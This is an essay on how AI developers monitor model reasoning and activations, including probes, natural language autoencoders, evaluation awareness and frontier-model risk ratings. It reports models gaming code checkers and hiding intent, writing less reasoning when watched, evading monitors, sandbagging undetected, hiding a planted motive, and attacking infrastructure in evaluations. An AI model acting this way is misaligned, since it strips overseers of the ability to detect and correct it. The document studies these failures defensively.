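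Their remedy rewards the model when its chain of thought predicts its output. For each question, the model writes 16 chains of thought. The reward depends on how likely an output is given its own chain, relative to its average likelihood across all 16. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is proportional to ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, before an adjustment for length. Genuine-looking working followed by an unrelated negative number scores badly because the working barely predicts the number. With this reward added, the model cheated less and its reasoning became more transparent.

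Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that a separate stage of such training can also repair monitorability that has already been damaged. They tested models whose reasoning had become less revealing through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and monitorability improved in all three cases. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had degraded the models on purpose. The reward also strengthens the link between text and output, which can happen without the text revealing more about the attribute a monitor is meant to detect. A stronger link is even less of a guarantee about the model's goals.

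Rewarding or penalising the text isn't always harmful. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes training with various pairs of rewards, one for the text and one for the output, on tasks such as tracking a series of coin flips. The researchers could predict from the pair how training would affect monitorability. When text that scores well also helps the model get the answer right, training reinforces useful reasoning.

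OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during reinforcement learning. Its investigation found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't exclude effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

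### Less need for the text, and more control over it

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracks two indirect measures of monitorability. *No-CoT capability* is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. *CoT controllability* is how well it can change its written reasoning on request. A rise in either suggests that monitorability is getting worse. A model with more no-CoT capability can take more reasoning steps without writing them down, which weakens the argument from layers. A model with more control over its written reasoning may be able to keep incriminating steps out of it.

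Both measures are tending to rise. No-CoT capability improves with some architecture changes and with lower *perplexity*, meaning the model predicts text better after its initial training. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test set fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a more recent model reached 0.76. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

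The change in controllability has been abrupt. OpenAI gave its models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to alter their reasoning. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports these success rates:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model that can control its written reasoning does not necessarily use that ability to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, the more controllable models were no better at evading a monitor. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies.

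More direct tests on Astra, however, agree with the proxies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examines monitorability under ordinary conditions and adversarial ones, including attempts to evade the monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. A passage from the card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, explains that when Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought contains less incriminating information.

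In one evaluation, telling Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought made it write less. According to Financial Express, some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no written reasoning, so a monitor limited to the chain of thought would have had nothing to read.

Astra also behaved better than its predecessor in some broader tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is less reassuring if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, because less revealing text would then have lowered the count even if the behaviour had stayed the same.

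Developers can keep some of the monitorability they are losing. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. A developer whose competitors use the larger model has an obvious reason to avoid that expense.

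The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and recommends it as one of several layers of defence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, goes further and proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until they reached a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one possible successor.

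## What internal activations add

An overseer with access to the machines that run a model can record its activations even when the model writes down less of its reasoning. The model computes these numbers whether or not it writes anything, so even a simulated attack that consists only of tool calls produces activations. Activations are hard to interpret. An overseer can use a probe to answer one fixed question about a list of them, while a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, generates an English description of the list.

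### How a probe reads activations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes that flag conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They worked as follows:

1. They had GPT-4o write high-stakes messages, such as a complaint about dangerous negligence on a building site, and low-stakes ones, such as an argument about where to have dinner. They removed messages that a few telltale words gave away.
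2. They ran the messages through an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, and recorded the activations at layer 31 of 80, which gave one list of numbers per token.
3. They fitted a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum came out high for high-stakes messages and low for the others.
4. They applied the same weights to conversations from other sources, including medical dialogues.

Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had fitted weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −2 and a constant of 0.1. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results to the constant gives 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. A standard formula turns this into a score between 0 and 1, here 1/(1 + e⁻¹·¹) ≈ 0.75, and the overseer flags scores above a chosen threshold. The simplest way to score a whole conversation is to average over its tokens. The probe that did best on the development data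 also learned which tokens to weight most.

That probe's average AUROC on the development data was above 0.95. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, however, it caught only 43 per cent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 per cent for the best language-model monitor. Its main advantage was that it needed only about a millionth of the computation, because the model had already computed the activations.

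GPT-4o had labelled the conversations from their text alone, so the text already contained the information the probe extracted. The probe's output is also weak evidence of the model's aims, since a question about a drug overdose is high-stakes whatever the model is trying to do.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can only detect what its makers thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method developed at Anthropic. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone.

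Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers instead rewarded the verbalizer when the reconstructor's numbers came out close to the original. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. They then trained for reconstruction, penalizing the verbalizer for drifting from this readable style.

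They measured success as the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The summaries alone brought the FVE to 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description may not be true even if the activation can be reconstructed well from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation.

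Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one publicly released autoencoder, using its own reconstructor as the judge. The verbalizer's description of an activation matched it better than descriptions from other conversations did in all 320 comparisons. But the original description matched better than a version with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. Rewording the descriptions did little harm, so the verbalizer and reconstructor don't seem to have developed a private code. The false claims were all about the content of the conversation, which anyone can check, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's own processing.

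Anthropic's own checks also found many errors. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions were right about general topics 64 per cent of the time, but about specific quotations or numbers only 24 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes instead of relying on single claims. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at neighbouring tokens, because they found such claims were more often true.

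### Suspicion that a model doesn't write down

OpenAI's published rates of suspected testing counted only suspicion that models expressed in writing. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used an autoencoder to look for suspicion that the model had not written down. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. A grading model then counted a transcript as showing awareness of testing if any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 per cent of them.

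Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a method that describes a model's internal activations in words. On 10 of 16 evaluations, these descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The rates were 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16 per cent on a test for destructive actions, but less than 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude.ai. In one scenario, the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, and declined. Its reasoning didn't mention a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

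Each transcript is checked at 50 tokens, so small error rates add up. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be flagged by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). But the same errors should also occur in real conversations, where fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts were flagged, which implies fewer than about one wrong description in 5,000. Random errors are therefore unlikely to explain the 26 per cent rate on tests, unless test material is especially prone to them.

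Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed when it should:

- It was higher on evaluations than in real use.
- It rose when they added a direction to the model's activations that they had derived from prompts announcing a test, and fell when they subtracted it.
- It fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations that they rewrote to look more realistic, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. One rewrite turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment.

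These checks support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not to estimate the probability that the model suspects a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote about a test. A sample of 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model expressed the suspicion, and even descriptions of tokens right beside such a passage omitted it.

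Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state that registered only artificial wording or exam formatting would pass the same three checks. This is a good reason not to call the state a belief, but it matters less to a developer who wants to know whether test results will carry over to real use, because a model could also behave differently in response to exam formatting. However, the checks show only that the model registers signs of a test, while evaluation awareness as used so far also requires that its behaviour depend on them. Evidence of that comes from other models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that removing mentions of testing from models' reasoning made covert actions more common, and adding them made covert actions rarer.

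### From a concept to an aim

Suppose a probe indicates that the coding agent's activations contain the concept "only the visible tests count". Before concluding that the agent aims only to pass the visible tests, the developer has to establish that the activations represent this concept, that the agent uses it, that it functions as an aim, and that the agent would have the same aim in other situations.

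A probe meant to detect test gaming can give the right answers by detecting something else. If most of the test-gaming programs in its training data were short, it may have learned to detect short programs. The developer can test it on long programs that game the tests and short ones that don't.

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change its activations and check whether its output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". The autoencoder's description of the activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words too, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the model's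 most common rhymes, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. In its instructions, the model was told that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activations to match. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. The meaning of the edit, not just its wording, seems to have influenced the choice.

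Šekrst and Geld accept that the state is causally connected to the choice, but point out that it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a disposition towards a particular output, none of which needs to be an aim. An honest coding agent also represents which tests are visible, and may use that information to decide which to run first.

One sign that an internal state reflects an aim is that it appears before the action it is supposed to explain. In one test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method that traces influences inside the model indicated that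 it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer.

A case involving Claude Mythos Preview looks more like evidence of an aim. The model was told not to use macros, but it used one and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". It wrote nothing about a grader. A verbalizer's descriptions of its activations, as quoted by The Decoder, included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". This phrase connects the action with a purpose, but the verbalizer often gets details wrong. A developer could test whether the model had that purpose by telling it that nobody will check the code, or by giving it a different way to mislead the checker.

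Even a genuine aim may be limited to one prompt. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, small changes to the prompt or the size of the reward changed the model's answers, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface. The reading is therefore weak evidence of what the model would aim for under other instructions.

Better evidence of a lasting aim comes from an auditing exercise. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed was favoured by reward models, which score outputs during training. The trained model put chocolate in every recipe and broke coding conventions, among many other quirks, and concealed why. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes linked such quirks to known flaws in reward models, even for general prompts. According to Anthropic, an AI auditor given the descriptions but not the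 training data found the underlying motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent.

In this case the researchers knew the motive because they had planted it. When nobody has planted one, a developer who infers a motive from the activations still has to predict what the model will do in new situations and check those predictions.

### Why a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove absence

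Mahran's warning about unflagged activations matters in practice because a linear probe can give the same score to activations that lead to very different behavior. For example, a probe that adds two numbers with equal weight scores both (3, 1) and (1, 3) as 4. Additional probes help only if researchers have suitable examples to train them on.

The result also depends on which layer the researchers examine. In the auditing exercise, autoencoders trained on a later layer still produced mentions of individual quirks, but not of the reward models that connected them, so an auditor who had chosen that layer could have missed the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model may not be able to put some information into words. For example, a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular trigger, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect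 it in the activations.

The absence of an alarm from a probe is still only weak evidence that a conversation is not high-stakes. If 1 per cent of conversations are high-stakes, and McKenzie and colleagues' probe is set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest, an alarm raises the probability that a conversation is high-stakes from 1 per cent to 30 per cent. No alarm lowers it only to 0.58 per cent.

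Failing to find a hidden motive is even weaker evidence. If an audit finds a motive in 15 per cent of the models that have one, and never reports one in a model that doesn't, then one audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden motive from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent. Repeating the audit helps if the failures are independent, but not if every attempt examines the wrong layer.

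### What activations add to the full text

A result by Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, seems to imply that activations can never add anything. Let *O* be everything the overseer can observe up to some point, *A* the activations, and *T* the property the overseer wants to detect. A fixed, deterministic model computes its activations from its input. If *O* includes all of that input, it determines *A*, and therefore

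*I*(*T*; *A* | *O*) = 0

An observer with unlimited computing power could run the model on the text and obtain the activations, so recording them would add no information. Gao concludes that a successful probe shows that information is accessible, but not that the model has a hidden intent. Real observers have limited computing power, so a probe can still save them much work.

Anwar and colleagues, however, analyse a performance gap between monitors that read activations and monitors that read the chain of thought. They also doubt that their main framework covers properties of the model itself, such as its awareness of its situation. A gap can arise because the chain of thought isn't the whole input, or because the monitor has too little computing power. A more basic way to reconcile the two papers can be inferred from Gao's assumptions, although Gao doesn't prove it.

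Gao's equation is about one known model. Suppose the overseer doesn't know whether a text came from W, the agent that wants working code, or from Y, the agent whose aim only the probe revealed. Each is equally likely, and both would write exactly the same text. The text then leaves the overseer at 50 per cent. But W and Y have different weights, so they can compute different activations from that text, and a probe that distinguishes these activations also identifies the agent. If *M* stands for which model is running, then

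*I*(*M*; *A* | *O*) = 1 bit, while *I*(*T*; *A* | *O*, *M*) = 0

If we know which model produced a text, the text determines the activations, but if we don't, the activations can reveal which model it was. Models that write the same text can have different goals, so activations can be evidence of a goal even though Gao's result is correct.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, give an example of activations that distinguish two models. They used models trained to conceal a secret word and had an autoencoder describe how each one's activations differed from the original model's. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

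Denamganaï likewise concludes that a monitor reading activations can outperform one reading the transcript, but only on questions that can't be answered from the transcript. This fits the security study by Li and colleagues, in which probes did no better than text classifiers. An agent's aim can't be determined from the transcript whenever agents with different aims would write the same one.

### Would knowing all the weights settle the goal?

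One might object that a developer knows which model is running because it has the weights. An unlimited observer with the weights and the text could compute the activations, so recording them would again add no information. Whether that observer would also know the model's goal depends on what a goal is.

On the predictive account, the observer could learn everything that matters from the weights, because together with the scaffolding and the rule for choosing tokens, they determine how likely the agent is to take each action in any situation. The observer could therefore distinguish W from Z, the agent that no test or monitor had exposed. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity between goals and planners would remain, but it wouldn't affect predictions about this version of the agent.

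On the representation account, the weights determine every internal state the model could have, but an observer would still need to know which states count as goals. On the training account, the weights aren't enough to identify the model's goals, because different rewards could have produced the same weights.

Overseers can't run a model on every input, so they need a practical way to tell from its internals whether it produces good results for the right reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has asked whether such a method always exists. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a model that predicts what cameras will show. The model may predict smiling faces because people will be happy or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The same question arises for a coding agent that predicts its tests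 will pass.

ARC illustrates the difficulty with prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* might be prime by choosing a smaller number *a* and dividing *aⁿ* by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. Most other numbers fail within a few choices of *a*, but rare ones called Carmichael numbers pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass the same test for different reasons.

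The Rabin–Miller test can distinguish primes from numbers like 561, which pass the Fermat test but aren't prime. If *n* is prime, 1 and *n* − 1 are the only positive numbers below *n* whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. But 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. The Rabin–Miller test looks for extra numbers like 67. Nothing in the Fermat test points to this improvement, and ARC notes that people had the weaker test for many years before they found a robust one.

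ARC hopes that an efficient method can distinguish any two sufficiently different mechanisms. Its post reports no known clear counterexample, but gives only about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. If no efficient method exists, better interpretability tools won't help, and the model couldn't give an honest answer even if its training rewarded one. The weights could then determine an agent's goal without anyone being able to work it out.

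ARC is looking for methods that work in the worst case, so even one artificial counterexample would matter to it. Such a counterexample wouldn't show that the difference between W and Z is hard to detect in practice.

### Can internal evidence find deceptive AI?

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper by Smith and colleagues on deception detectors, argued in 2025 that interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, will not reliably find deceptive AI. He considers current methods noisy, warns that a system might learn to hide its intentions from them, and recommends using them as one layer of defence among several. The later results for autoencoders support his doubts about reliability, since the autoencoders' descriptions often contain false details and most attempts to find the planted motive failed.

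An unreliable method can still be worth using if its users can check what it finds. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and in one case before anything in the message hinted at Russian. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for the training data and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such pairs. If the descriptions had been wrong, the researchers would only have lost the time they spent searching.

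Nanda's objection therefore applies most strongly when a developer wants to release a model because its activations show nothing suspicious, and less strongly when a suspicious reading starts an investigation that uses other evidence.

Some researchers who share his doubts about interpretability think he relies too much on chains of thought. They expect the most dangerous systems may reason in a form people can't read. The decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra makes this concern more pressing and strengthens the case for studying activations, even with imperfect tools.

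At present, though, autoencoders require too much compute to replace monitors that read the text. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical to cover, and coding agents often produce them. An auditor therefore has to choose which parts to read, and may miss the few tokens where the evidence appears, as happened in the blackmail evaluation.

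## Why risk level is not a property of the model alone

Working out an agent's goal from its weights would not be enough to tell how much harm to expect from it. The harm also depends on which passwords the agent will hold, who will give it instructions and whether anyone will check its work, and none of this is in the weights. Ziosi and colleagues note that even a frontier system's abilities vary with its context, its prompt and the tools connected to it.

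### What goes into a risk estimate

The expected harm from one kind of act, such as stealing customer records, has five components:

| Component | What it measures | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | how likely an attempt is to succeed with a given level of access | outputs and actions in demanding tests |
| Propensity | how often the model makes an attempt when it has the chance | all three channels |
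| Opportunity | how often a deployment offers the chance, and with what access | permissions, users and workload |
| Safeguards | what share of attempts something stops or reverses | tests of the safeguards |
| Severity | how much harm a successful attempt does | knowledge of the people and systems affected |

The three channels are directly relevant to capability and propensity. They also affect the safeguards, some of which are monitors that read these channels. Opportunity and severity depend almost entirely on factors outside the model.

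Suppose a model tries to copy customer records to an outside server in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and does a million tasks a year. It therefore makes 100 attempts. If it has no credentials for the database, 1 per cent of them succeed, and if it has credentials, 50 per cent do. The expected number of thefts per year is

without credentials: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.01 = 1

with credentials: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.50 = 50

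The model is the same in both deployments, so a monitor would count the same 100 attempts and find the same plans in the chain of thought and the same activations behind them. Yet the risk differs fiftyfold. The results of the attempts would eventually reveal the difference, but only after some had succeeded. The first deployment also has a 37 per cent chance of going a year without a theft, so a theft-free year is weak evidence about the model.

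A safeguard that stops 98 per cent of attempts would bring the second deployment back to one theft a year. If the database holds medical histories instead of email addresses, each theft does more harm, even though the model is again unchanged.

### One model, several risk levels

For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly, and its safeguards are more permissive.

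OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the attack (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If so, the agents were much more dangerous in the evaluation than they would have been in public use.

A risk rating can also change because someone discovers a flaw in a safeguard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document of that name, describes how Anthropic revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding that a classifier had left a gap for eleven months. The models' capabilities had not changed during that time, but their safeguards had been weaker than Anthropic thought.

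Better behaviour doesn't necessarily lower the risk either. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic compared the model to a mountain guide whose skill lets them take climbers to more dangerous places. If a new model attempts a harmful act half as often as its predecessor, but each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed, the expected harm is five times greater. People also tend to give more access to a model they trust, which raises the risk further.

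### Why failing a test doesn't prove inability

A developer can argue that a model is low-risk because it lacks a dangerous ability, but it is hard to show that the ability is missing. If the model fails a test, that shows only that it didn't do the task under the conditions of that test.

Sometimes a model performs poorly because of the test conditions. Claude Opus 5 failed some experiments in Anthropic's testing and apparently spent eight hours of one 24-hour study idle. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that no sensible user would let a model waste a third of a $10,000 study without stepping in. The risk depends on what a skilled user could get out of the model, so a test without such a user may underestimate it.

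A model that could succeed but doesn't is even harder to test. Mahran proves that if a model gives exactly the replies a weaker one would, nobody can tell the two apart by their behaviour. Neither better prompts nor a sharper evaluator helps. Anyone who argues from behavioural tests alone that a model lacks an ability therefore has to assume that it performed as well as it could.

Exactly imitating a weaker model is very hard, though. The imitator would have to reproduce the weaker model's particular mistakes on every question an evaluator might ask, including newly written ones. In the published work that Mahran cites, models matched a weaker model's abilities only approximately. An evaluator could detect an approximate copy, but only if they were skilled enough and asked a question on which the two models differ.

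Mahran's proof also covers only the model as it stands. Evaluators who can change the weights have more options:

- They can train the model a little further. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples can be enough to undo "unlearning", which is meant to keep harmful abilities out of open-weight models. An ability that returns so quickly was probably never gone.
- They can add random noise to the weights. Noise would normally make a model worse, so a rise in its score suggests that it had been underperforming. Mahran cites findings of this kind, but predicts that the rise will be smaller on tasks that need more layers of processing.
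- They can test a version with less safety training, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5.5 in a simulated influence campaign.

Changing a model can also reveal its propensities. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of evaluation awareness. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

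None of these methods gives a firm upper limit on what a model can do. Further training can teach an ability as well as reveal one, so the more examples it takes, the less the result shows about the original model. Training also needs correct examples, and for tasks beyond human ability there may not be any. Still, if a model fails the original test and fails again after these methods are applied, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than failing the original test alone.

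### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. This is a sensible way to handle tests that can't prove a capability is absent, because it treats unresolved doubt as a reason for protection. Three leading developers had done the same in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone build biological weapons.

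On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet its Critical threshold. A model qualifies if it satisfies either of two conditions:

1. Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems, and build working exploits for them.
2. Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

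Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. It might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that broke out of a browser's protections when someone opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

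The designation is a claim that an ability is present, so successes can support it directly. OpenAI still had to generalise from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems. If it generalised too far, the main downside is unnecessary caution.

The designation describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so it covers capability but leaves out most of the other components of risk. OpenAI judged those separately when it concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That conclusion is harder to support than the designation because it depends on some things not happening.

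OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much this protects against misuse depends on how persistent attackers are. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker also has to get past classifiers and account checks, but the calculation shows why OpenAI limits who can use the most advanced cyber abilities.

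To test whether models would take harmful actions on their own initiative, OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Each test gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach that infrastructure in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Both models ran without production safeguards, so the figures show what the models tend to do without them.

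This is a large improvement, but a model that never misbehaves in a test may still misbehave in use. A model that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests. A developer would need 30,000 clean tests, all representative of real use, to get equally strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate in the theft example. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the limitations in its system card to say that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

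OpenAI also relies on monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, and could sometimes get sabotage past them. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and thinks the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But the model that makes fewer attempts also makes attempts that are harder to catch. If it makes half as many and the monitors miss twice the share, the same number get through.

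OpenAI has since added an appendix to the Astra card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An always-on agent has more opportunities to cause harm than one that waits for a request, so a new product can need a new risk assessment even when it uses an existing model.

### How Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". For the reasoning, it refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which bases its argument on eight claims. They correspond fairly closely to the components of risk:

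- **Capability.** The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview examined abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing anything down.
- **Propensity.** Known misalignment has low expected harm. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour and has escaped notice is very unlikely, and the kind that appears only in some contexts has low expected harm. Deliberately engineered misalignment is also a low risk.
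- **Safeguards.** Anthropic would probably prevent or limit a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. It is less confident about the pervasive kind, where it considers this only "somewhat likely".
- **Opportunity and severity.** The analysis of possible routes to harm is sufficient.

Under the safeguards claim, Anthropic argues separately about internal and external use, and considers catastrophe from external use comparatively unlikely. It also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It therefore assigns different risks to the same models depending on where they are used and whether the damage is reversible.

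The report lists several ways the argument could fail. Models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, or recognise tests more often, and either would undermine the tests. Models' abilities and propensities might also change suddenly as they grow. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than expected.

In July, Anthropic made a simpler argument in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5: the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as very low risk, and it showed no new alignment problems. This comparison is less helpful for Opus 5.5, which matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations.

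According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, and is much less likely than recent models to exceed its instructions. However, in tests of agents without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. A model that is less inclined to cause harm on its own initiative can still be more inclined to help a user cause it. The "low" rating covers misalignment, not the risk of users misusing the model.

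Anthropic's ratings of weapons risk depend on claims about what a model can't do. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, partly because the model still has several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This assumes that a skilled team couldn't work around those weaknesses. The rating also depends on the threshold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, argues that Anthropic raised the threshold for replacing scarce expertise but called the change a clarification. A model that doesn't meet the new threshold could have met the old one.

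The misalignment rating was "very low" until August. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. A rating like this partly depends on how much the developer knows, so it can rise without any model becoming more dangerous.

Outsiders can check only part of the argument. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing. Reviewers with this much access can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence presented, but not whether that evidence is complete.

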